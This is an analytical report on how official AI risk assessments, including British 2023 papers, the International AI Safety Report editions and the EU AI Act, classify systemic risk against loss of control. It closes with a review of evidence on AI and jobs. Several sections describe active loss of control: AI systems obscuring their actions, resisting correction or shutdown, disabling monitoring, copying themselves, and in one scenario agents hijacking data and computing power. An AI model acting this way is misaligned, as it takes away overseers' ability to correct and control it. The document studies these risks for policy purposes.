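# How official AI risk assessments weigh systemic risk against loss of control

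## The official reports and the two kinds of risk they compare

Since 2023, governments and intergovernmental bodies have written or commissioned a series of reports on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This report calls them official assessments, whether or not they state the policy of the body behind them. They cover many dangers, including fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Two of the dangers they cover, systemic risk and loss of control, are large in scale and can arise without anyone intending harm. Systemic risk is the risk of harm from wide use of AI across society and the economy, for example through lost jobs or a growing dependence on AI for decisions. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

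Systemic risk and loss of control often appear in the same document. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the section on labour markets follows the one on loss of control and has the same internal headings. The report does not rank the risks by seriousness, although ranking is close to the purpose of the series. According to the report, governments started the series so that institutions could act on these risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". How well institutions can use official reports to do this depends on the reports' vocabulary, and on who wrote each one, for whom and under what rules.

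### Basic terms

The glossary of the 2026 edition defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", so a comparison of risks has to consider both. Suppose one danger has a 50% chance of hurting a thousand people and another has a 0.05% chance of hurting a million. Multiplying the figures gives an expected 500 people hurt in each case, though the two dangers call for different precautions. Even if losing control of AI would be worse than a wave of unemployment, it may therefore not be the greater risk. Learning that unemployment is more likely helps little unless we also know how much more likely it is.

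The assessments mostly concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, like ChatGPT, rather than only one, like a chess program. The most capable of these are called frontier AI. The British government's 2023 definition of frontier AI covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. The boundary between general-purpose and narrow AI has also moved. In 2023 the British government left out the image generator DALL-E 3 and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because it considered them too narrow. Bengio and colleagues, however, list DALL-E 3 and AlphaFold 3 as examples of general-purpose AI.

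Misalignment means that an AI system has goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to reach that spot rather than collect the coin. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, because a capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction. But the British discussion paper of 2023 also treats discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, since the developers did not intend it. "Misalignment" in an official document therefore does not necessarily refer to machines escaping control.

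### The three British papers of October 2023

The British government published a discussion paper and two annexes in late October 2023, a week before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the UK the "first country in the world to formally summarise the risks". The three papers differ in their sources and in how far ahead they look.

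The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), names no author. *Captain's Log, Stardate 2023* (2023), a post on the legal blog *Technology's Legal Edge*, attributes the paper's definition of frontier AI to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials wrote the paper to inform the summit's discussions, and it groups individual risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Eight outside experts commented on it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton.

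According to a disclaimer, the paper does not represent the government's policy position or the views of the eight reviewers, who "only provided comments for consideration". The UK government added that it had omitted many risks and that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks". The paper's conclusion is a call for more research. A paper designed this way can show that a danger deserves study, but it is less useful for judging which of two dangers is larger.

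Annex A, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence. Under its title stand the words "Not a statement of government policy." GO-Science worked on it from April to September 2023, reading the literature and consulting more than 50 experts, and looked ahead to 2030. Part of the result is a set of five scenarios. To build them, GO-Science took the five things that experts considered most uncertain and most important:

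- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and has access to it
- how well safety measures work
- how widely people use it
- how far countries cooperate

It then combined different outcomes of these into plausible stories, with help from more than 30 experts and several government departments.

Two of the five scenarios closely match the two kinds of risk. In "Unpredictable advanced AI", autonomous agents pursue the tasks their users set and cause damage on the way, including by hijacking other people's data and computing power. In "AI disrupts the workforce", most users consider the systems technically safe, and the harm comes through unemployment and poverty. The two should not be weighed against each other as forecasts. GO-Science wrote that scenarios are not predictions, and it deliberately left out any that were largely benign because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult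 futures. In April 2025 the government added a longer version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)*. By then GO-Science had consulted more than 70 experts across the two papers, and it acknowledged that in its haste to prepare for the summit it might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws on intelligence assessments as well as research, expert opinion and open sources. The press release's summary credits intelligence sources to the whole publication, but its description of the three parts mentions them only for Annex B. Annex B covers generative AI, meaning systems that create new content such as text or images. It excludes military risks and looks only about 18 months ahead. It is also the part that includes a probability yardstick, a table that matches phrases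 such as "highly unlikely" to percentage ranges.

Its definitions come from security work. It defines a risk as "a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts", without mentioning probability, and a threat as a malicious risk that involves an actor with intent. By these definitions, mass unemployment could be a risk but would probably not be a threat.

The short horizon matters more than the definitions. If the British intelligence analysts who wrote Annex B had expected a catastrophe in the 2030s, it would have fallen outside their remit, however severe they thought it. So if the annex leaves out a long-term danger, that is no evidence that they dismissed it, and the space it gives to near-term threats is little evidence of how they would have ranked those threats against later ones.

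### The mandate from Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report began at the same summit. On 2 November 2023, the countries represented at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared report on the science of frontier AI, as the summit's chair announced in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The announcement lists the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the work.

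The International AI Safety Report was to cover the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material", and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. It may describe measures that other people have proposed, but it may not recommend any. Readers therefore cannot infer priorities from its recommendations, as they often do with government documents. For example, a strategy paper that requests money to retrain workers before money to test AI systems reveals something about its authors' priorities.

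Under the original mandate, the writers were not supposed to add new material. If researchers had not estimated how likely an outcome was, the writers could report that gap but were not supposed to fill it with their own estimate.

### Who decides what the International AI Safety Report contains

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules in February 2024. When announcing them, the government said the rules were inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the United Nations. The rules give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers, content and wording.

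Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat (the administrative staff) try to bring the panel's members to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides, and a member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

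Another rule, which bears directly on loss of control, requires writers to state where experts agree and, where they disagree, to explain the disagreement and its reasons "in an objective manner". A report that follows this rule will describe a contested danger along with the case against it. If the report includes an alarming view, some experts hold it, but readers can't tell from its inclusion how many do or whether the writers share it.

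Governments and companies take part in producing the International AI Safety Reports, but they don't have the final say over the content. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page states that there was no industry or government influence over the content of the first full edition, which is accurate only about the final say. The UK commissioned the series, holds the copyright in the 2026 edition and supplies much of the secretariat, whose duties under the 2024 rules include coordinating edits after the panel has commented. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, which civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute also reviewed. The writers considered the reviewers' feedback and used what they thought appropriate.

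The report is also not a joint position of the participating states. A press release from the report's own office describes it as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations" (International AI Safety Report, 2025), but in practice that backing means nominating an adviser to its panel. The panel gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues, and the disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The report is therefore not evidence that governments agree that AI could escape human control or that it will destroy jobs.

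Some of the same people also worked on both the British papers and the international report, so where the documents agree, their conclusions are not fully independent. Bengio reviewed the discussion paper in 2023 and chaired the series that followed. Narayanan and the safety engineer John McDermid also reviewed the paper and are senior advisers to the 2026 edition.

### The editions from 2024 to 2026

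The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. It and the later editions cover only general-purpose AI. Under the rules, a second version was expected before the end of 2024, but it appeared in January 2025, as the first full edition. About 100 experts worked on it, and the chair's team presented it at a summit in Paris that February.

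By autumn 2025, an annual report was too slow. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) explained that significant changes now occurred within months and sometimes weeks. Published on 15 October, it covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Neither is a full survey, so a risk missing from them has not necessarily become less important.

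The second full edition followed in February 2026, in time for a summit in India. More than 30 people wrote it, led by Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The senior advisers range from Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies automation, to Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who have warned publicly about losing control of AI. The report lists 29 nations that nominated panel members, along with the United Nations (UN), the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Since Bletchley, New Zealand has joined the list, and the United States is no longer on it.

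The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included, but keeps labour markets and loss of control. The writers narrowed the scope partly to complement the UN's own scientific panel on AI, so the omissions do not show that they came to think the dropped topics minor. According to the United Nations, the panel will produce annual reports and thematic briefs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026.

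The 2026 edition covers evidence up to December 2025, so its statements about what AI systems can and cannot do describe the systems of that year. Much of the argument about loss of control depends on these statements.

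## How the reports sort risks into systemic risk and loss of control

People could lose control of AI by handing over decisions a few at a time until they can no longer take them back, even if every system does roughly what its owner asked. This depends much less on what the systems can do than other ways of losing control. Official assessments variously classify the danger as overreliance, a systemic risk, a kind of malfunction or a form of loss of control. The result of comparing systemic risk with loss of control can therefore depend on which assessment the reader uses.

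### An example that is hard to classify

Suppose five wholesalers supply a country's shops with food. One lets an AI system set its prices, order its stock and choose its hauliers. The system costs less than the staff it replaces and reacts within seconds, so the firm wins customers, and its four rivals adopt similar systems to keep up. Within a few years all five have dismissed the buyers who used to make these decisions, and the systems mostly react to one another. Managers notice that deliveries to some towns are getting worse, but they can't work out why. All five firms would like to go back to human buyers, but none can afford to do it alone, because it would first have to find and train the buyers and would then be slower and more expensive than its rivals.

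The harm in this story is structural, meaning that it comes from incentives, competition or dependence among many actors. No system deceives anyone, resists shutdown or breaks down, and nobody uses AI maliciously. But the case also comes close to the usual description of loss of control. Each manager can still switch off one system, but nobody controls what the five systems do together, and regaining that control would be very costly.

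### Two British schemes from the same month

The UK government's discussion paper sorts risks under three headings. Societal harms covers a degraded information environment, labour market disruption and bias. Misuse covers weapons-related science, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. The third heading covers only loss of control.

Before these headings, the discussion paper describes cross-cutting risk factors, which are technical and social conditions that could make several risks worse. One is competition among AI developers. Much of the harm from unsafe AI falls on people outside the company that built it, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. A developer that commits alone to strict safety standards may also fall behind its rivals. Another is market concentration. Training a frontier model costs so much that a few companies may come to dominate, and their lead may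 grow as they collect data from users.

Caution is expensive for the wholesalers too, but they use AI rather than develop it. The discussion paper covers their situation under loss of control. It names two factors that could contribute to loss of control. People may increasingly hand important decisions to AI systems, and AI systems may actively seek more influence. The factors can work together, since it would be easier for a system that already runs much of an economy to gain more influence.

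The officials' account of how organisations hand decisions to AI closely matches the example. Organisations delegate because AI is at least as effective as human judgement, or because it is cheaper, and people tend to overrate its reliability. As production comes to depend on AI, restoring human control costs more. Removing the systems may also become risky, because they may have changed their surroundings in ways that people don't understand. Under this scheme, the wholesalers have lost control, and the buyers who lost their jobs there have suffered a societal harm.

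Annex A has a different arrangement. GO-Science expected future risks to fall into eight categories:

- new capabilities for malicious actors
- misapplication of AI by people who mean no harm
- poor performance at the intended task, for example biased decisions
- unintended outcomes when AI systems interact with one another
- effects of AI's interaction with society, politics and the economy
- loss of human control and oversight, after which an autonomous model takes harmful actions
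- overreliance on AI systems that people cannot later undo
- public concern that prevents society from gaining the benefits of AI

Most of these categories describe how a harm comes about rather than what the harm is, so unemployment has no category of its own. Loss of control is narrower here than in the discussion paper because it covers only cases where an autonomous model goes on to do something harmful. The example of the wholesalers therefore belongs under overreliance, though the categories overlap and it could also go under interactions between AI systems or interactions with the economy.

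The category about unrealised benefits has a counterpart in the discussion paper, where officials called a loss of trust in AI the overarching risk because it could permanently deny people the technology's advantages. The officials probably wanted to explain why a government keen on AI was publishing a paper about its dangers, rather than to rank public distrust above both mass unemployment and machines escaping control.

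Annex A also describes three pathways by which AI could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. In the misalignment pathway, a highly autonomous system that can improve itself pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and it avoids correction or shutdown. In the single-point-of-failure pathway, intense competition leaves one company so far ahead that its model controls several key systems, or underlies the other models that control them, and these then fail in unexpected ways. In the overreliance pathway, people give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on something they do not fully understand.

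Competition leads to single points of failure and growing dependence drives overreliance, so both risks are largely structural. GO-Science's pathways therefore don't support the common assumption that only loss of control is catastrophic and that structural risks are milder and slower.

According to Annex A, AI could threaten human existence only if a model gained control of something as consequential as weapons or finance, whether people handed over that control or the model took it, and then used it while defeating people's countermeasures. These conditions describe misalignment well, but they don't describe overreliance, in which people may have countermeasures but be unable to use them without serious harm to themselves. The wholesalers' systems don't have to defeat any countermeasures, because each firm could switch off its own system but would go out of business if it did.

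### What counts as systemic in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks since its interim edition, and has always put loss of control under malfunctions. In the UK government's 2024 interim edition, loss of control came after faulty products and bias, and in the 2026 edition it follows a section on unreliable systems.

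"Malfunction" is an awkward label for some of the risks it covers. According to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), malfunctions can cause serious harm even when users don't intend any. But its section on loss of control also covers people who might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either to cause harm or because they believe humanity should give way to superior machines. Bengio and colleagues kept this possibility under malfunctions in 2026, although a terrorist who orders an AI system to resist shutdown seems to belong under malicious use.

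*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system-safety response to the 2025 edition, makes the broader objection that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. The wholesalers' systems, for example, could be perfectly reliable and still leave the firms unable to change course.

The contents of the systemic category have changed much more than its name. In both the interim edition and the 2025 edition, it had six topics:

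- labour markets
- the divide between countries that lead in AI research and development and the rest
- market concentration and single points of failure
- the environment
- privacy
- copyright

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept the section on labour markets, gave the other five topics no section of their own and added one on risks to human autonomy. They did this largely because they focused more narrowly on emerging risks.

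The older list of systemic risks, in the 2025 edition, seems to have held whatever was neither malicious nor an obvious malfunction. The edition borrows a definition of systemic risks as broader societal risks of AI deployment, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". Market concentration fits this definition well. If hospitals and banks all rely on a few AI systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once, and no single hospital's choice would have caused the problem. Privacy fits less well, because one of the dangers in that section is that a model reveals sensitive information from its training data, which can happen with just one model. Copyright fits even less well, because developers collect the disputed works before they deploy anything.

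Bengio and colleagues' definition of systemic risk, which is based on the wide use of AI, is close to the term's everyday meaning. But the category no longer has a section on single points of failure, the topic closest to what bankers mean by systemic risk and one of Annex A's three routes to catastrophe. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that it reviews impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and "concentration of power". The chapter on risks has sections on labour markets and autonomy but not on concentration of power.

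The new topic, autonomy, is people's ability to set and act on goals that reflect their own values. Most of the section is about whether individuals think less critically when they use AI, trust automated advice too readily or become emotionally dependent on chatbots. These are effects of widespread use, so they meet the definition, but they have little to do with competition between firms.

The 2025 edition covers competition in its chapter on risk management, outside the chapter on risks. Bengio and colleagues list it among the societal challenges for risk management and policymaking, and discuss it as a market failure. A firm that takes extra time for safety tests may lose customers to less careful rivals, and governments may face a similar trade-off if they think other countries aren't slowing down. The report treats competition as an obstacle to managing risks rather than a risk in its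 own right, which is close to the discussion paper's view of it as a cross-cutting factor.

The way the reports sort risks affects how severe each category looks. The 2026 chapter on risks puts risks to jobs and personal autonomy under systemic risks and possible human extinction under loss of control, so loss of control will look far worse to someone who reads only that chapter. That difference comes partly from the evidence and arguments, and partly from the editors' choice of which structural dangers to classify as systemic.

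### Active and passive loss of control

The international report has also changed how it treats people handing decisions over to AI. The interim edition considered this mainly as something that could make loss of control more likely. It said that economic pressure may favour automation despite its possible harms, and that people who rely too much on AI agents will find it harder to oversee them. It also raised concerns about using AI to automate decisions in government, the military and the courts.

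The 2025 edition distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making it difficult for people to shut them down. Passive loss of control happens when people delegate important decisions to AI and no longer have meaningful oversight, because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because people trust the systems and no rule requires them to check. The edition added that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose.

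Active cases can be intended, meaning someone designed or instructed the system to undermine control, or unintended. Researchers have paid most attention to the unintended ones. Passive cases have received "particularly limited study", according to the 2025 edition, which covered them in one paragraph and devoted the rest of its section to active cases.

In 2025, the wholesalers' passive loss of control counted as a malfunction, although no system had failed. In a footnote in 2026, Bengio and colleagues restricted their section on loss of control to active scenarios, explaining that the section on human autonomy partly discusses scenarios similar to the passive ones. This moved the wholesalers' problem from malfunctions to systemic risks.

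This is easy to miss because the main definition remained broad. Bengio and colleagues require only that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", whereas the 2025 edition required only that there be no clear path to regaining it. If anything, the mention of cost makes the newer wording fit passive cases better, since people in those cases can often regain control if they will pay for it. A reader who skips the footnote will think the definition covers the wholesalers, although the rest of the section is about AI systems that undermine oversight.

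The 2026 edition is therefore referring to active loss of control when it calls the likelihood of loss of control uncertain or states that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. Passive loss of control only requires systems to be useful enough for organisations to depend on them, not to be able to deceive people or evade oversight.

### The legal meaning in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk differently from all of the above. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society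 as a whole. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from a model's developer to the firms that build products on it and their customers.

A model that escapes human control could meet every part of this definition. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists risks that need attention, including unintended problems of control related to alignment with human intent and models that make copies of themselves. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, lists loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks. In EU law, then, loss of control is one kind of systemic risk, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is greater.

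Both full editions of the international report note this difference. The 2025 edition explains that the Act applies the term to models with a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as the computing power used in training and the number of users. Bengio and colleagues describe the Act's systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm". Neither description shows how much the two ideas differ. The international report calls a risk systemic because it goes beyond what any individual model can do, whereas the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to what the most advanced models can do.

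As a result, the harm might qualify as a systemic risk under the Act if the five wholesalers use products built on the most advanced models, but probably wouldn't if they use small, cheap models that are a few years old, even though the shops would be just as badly off. Mass unemployment would clearly affect society as a whole, but to qualify it would have to result specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and automating much office work may not require them.

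As an illustration, suppose experts agreed that passive loss of control had a 10% chance of occurring this century and active loss of control a 1% chance, and that the two could not both occur. Under the discussion paper's definition, the probability of loss of control would be 11%. Under the 2026 edition's, it would be 1%, and most or all of the other 10% would count as systemic risk. Under the AI Act, the whole 11% could count as systemic risk. A British official who called loss of control the greater danger and a reader of the 2026 edition who called systemic risk the greater danger might therefore hold the same beliefs about what is likely to happen.

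### The gradual disempowerment criticism

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and tools such as voting and consumer choice may become less effective.

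The effects could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many employees may gain political influence and use it to obtain laws that favour further automation, which leaves people with less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argued that this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, without the abrupt takeover that AI safety researchers more often discuss and without any AI system that sets out to seize power.

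The argument suggests that gradual disempowerment fits neither category in official assessments. Sections on loss of control tend to cover AI systems that misbehave, but gradual disempowerment may happen without any misbehavior. Sections on systemic risks tend to divide the problem into issues such as jobs and privacy, none of which seems likely to end human control over the future.

If the criticism is that governments had overlooked the mechanism, it is wrong about the discussion paper, which appeared more than a year before Kulveit and colleagues' paper. In the discussion paper, officials wrote that AI systems may steer society in a direction "at odds with its long-term interests", even if no developer intends it. They added that people might find this hard to stop even if many of them could see it happening, and compared the problem to climate change. They put all of this under loss of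 control, so it did not fall between categories.

The discussion paper leaves out some of the argument. Its subheading refers to handing control to "misaligned AI systems", and its examples are recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, every system could do what its operator wants. The paper covers the whole subject in a few paragraphs, which concentrate on economic dependence and do not explain why institutions might stop serving people once they no longer need them.

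The criticism is stronger against the 2026 edition, where the parts of the wholesalers' story fall under different sections. The dismissed buyers come under labour markets, and the managers' loss of skill and trust in automated decisions come under autonomy. The commercial pressure to adopt AI comes up both under loss of control and in the chapter on risk management. Near the end of the section on autonomy, Bengio and colleagues consider how these parts might combine. Weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, and small effects on individuals could build up across economic, political and social systems until they set off larger ones. But Bengio and colleagues list these possibilities among the gaps in the evidence and call them "highly speculative".

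The writing group for the 2026 edition knew about the idea, since it included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors. A more likely explanation for this treatment than ignorance is that the report summarises existing research, and the 2025 edition had already found very little on passive loss of control. A report of this kind will give little space to a danger that few people have studied, wherever its editors put it.

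It is also reasonable to separate active from passive loss of control, because they call for different evidence and different remedies. Researchers can test whether a model tries to disable its monitoring, but to learn whether the wholesalers could still manage without it, someone would have to examine the firms rather than the model. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposed "reliance drill", in which an organisation checks whether its employees depend too heavily on AI. The disadvantage of separating the two dangers is that they can make each other worse, as the British officials noted in 2023. If one of the wholesalers' systems began to resist its operators, the firm would have no buyers left to take over from it.

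## What the reports say about systemic risks, and where experts disagree

Economists broadly agree that AI can put people out of work, but they disagree about how many will lose their jobs, how soon, and whether the losses have already begun. The International AI Safety Report has more evidence on jobs than on any other systemic risk. For human autonomy, market concentration, single points of failure and the global divide in AI research, the report has some good measurements of how people use AI and who builds it, but far fewer of the resulting harm.

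### How AI could reduce employment

Bengio and colleagues say that when workers become more productive, firms may cut jobs or wages unless demand for the work grows enough to keep everyone busy. Suppose a translation agency employs ten people, and AI tools let each of them translate 25% more per day. The agency then needs only eight translators if customers order no more than before, but twelve if lower prices lead customers to order 50% more. The 25% is realistic, since most experiments in real workplaces have found gains of 15–30%.

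Counting jobs can miss part of the harm. The 2026 edition cites work by the economists Autor and Thompson, who say the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes over the expert tasks in a job, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and wages fall. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more skill, so wages rise and employment falls.

Both full editions cite an estimate by Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The estimate measures exposure, meaning that AI could technically perform or complement tasks in those jobs. A doctor whose notes AI writes up and a translator whom AI replaces could both count as exposed, so the 60% is not a forecast of job losses.

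### What the 2026 edition found about jobs

By the end of 2025, researchers had found little effect of AI on total employment. Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, and Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, found no relationship between employment and AI use or exposure.

Narrower studies did find effects. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that in the four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Clients can stop hiring freelancers at short notice, so these declines may be an early sign of what will happen to employees, or freelancers may be easier to replace.

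The evidence on young workers covers more of the economy. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen for younger workers since ChatGPT's release but held steady or risen for older ones. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found a similar pattern in résumés and job postings. In the UK, Klein Teeselink found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. The difference between age groups makes a general slump in these occupations a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because firms in trouble often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

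Both findings can be right. If exposed occupations employ a fifth of all workers, and a tenth of those are just starting their careers, a 10% fall in employment among these early-career workers lowers total employment by only 0.2%. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in national statistics, although it would be serious for the people affected.

Bengio and colleagues expect that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but they call the size and timing of the effects uncertain. They also acknowledge that few countries collect data on which workers actually use AI, so most studies rely on measures of exposure to AI instead.

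### Why economists disagree about future job losses

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Economists such as Anton Korinek and Daniel Susskind argue that if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment could fall significantly. In the past, workers replaced by machines could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply, there may be few such tasks left.

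Economists who expect smaller effects can point to earlier waves of automation. These caused severe hardship for the workers they displaced, but many workers' real wages rose strongly in the longer term, partly because new technologies also created new kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI will create new kinds of work on a large scale.

Economists also disagree about how quickly AI will affect jobs. A firm may not replace a worker even if AI can do the job, because it must first reorganise and the system may cost more than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that businesses could profitably automate only 23% of the visual tasks that computer vision might be able to do. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% the previous December. However, the 2025 *International AI Safety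 Report* found that while 27% of firms using AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, only 5% reported any change in employment. More than half of those changes were increases.

Some apparent disagreements are about different periods. In July 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Two months later, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covered three scenarios from Anthropic for how AI might disrupt American jobs. The headline referred to a four-year period. McCrory was describing the present and the scenarios describe possible futures, so both could be correct.

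The same goes for an open letter that hundreds of economists signed in July 2026, which warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). An economist could sign that while doubting that AI had cost many jobs so far. Other economists expect milder effects even in the long run. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) was reasonably confident that AI would not cause unemployment as high as in 2009–13 for a longer period, but did expect large and often unpleasant shifts between kinds of work over years and probably decades.

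### Employment data from late 2026

Signs of weak hiring have accumulated since the 2026 edition's cut-off in December 2025, but researchers still can't say how much of the weakness AI has caused.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published a report on American white-collar jobs. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report's main finding was that the US had about 31.9 million of these jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

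A little over half of the 1.5 million is job growth that never happened, so the figure is not a count of jobs that AI has destroyed. The size of that part depends on the assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued. The researchers also named two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. *Rough time for office workers* (Burning Glass Institute, 2026) reports that the main white-collar sectors have been losing jobs since late 2022, around when ChatGPT came out, and few firms could have reorganised around it so quickly.

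Another of the report's findings is better evidence about AI because it compares industries. Where AI use was widespread, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed. The fall was modest, since if 20 in every 100 postings had been entry-level, it would mean a drop to about 19. The comparison is also imperfect, because the industries that adopted AI fastest may be the ones that overhired during the pandemic.

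RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training for workers whose jobs AI may change. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. This is a reason to look for confirmation of the figures elsewhere, though they may be correct.

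*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper that the US Census Bureau published in September, provides some confirmation. Among new college graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A count of employed graduates would not show that kind of harm.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring had increased in 2025 and 13% said it had decreased, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). However, the survey counted employers rather than jobs, and one bank that cancels its graduate programme could cut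 more jobs than dozens of small firms add by each hiring one more trainee.

On 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale published an analysis that again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) found no effect on employment but did find one on pay.

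Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude models to sort 321 occupations by their use of AI. They compared how pay changed in high-use and low-use occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the high-use group was 6.7% lower, and the effect was strongest among the lowest earners. They assume that without AI, pay in both groups would have moved in parallel. If something else held down pay in the high-use occupations after 2023, they would be wrongly attributing its effect to AI.

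Together, the late-2026 data strengthen the 2026 edition's finding about people at the start of their careers but do not change its finding about total employment.

### Human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that using AI can weaken skills, encourage uncritical trust and create emotional dependence, but most of it covers short periods.

On lost skills, the reports cite a clinical study in which doctors used AI to help detect tumours. After three months, their ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6%. This is worrying because they were trained professionals doing important work, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in the clinic caused the drop. The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. In Gerlich's study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a critical thinking questionnaire. But the participants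 rated themselves, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

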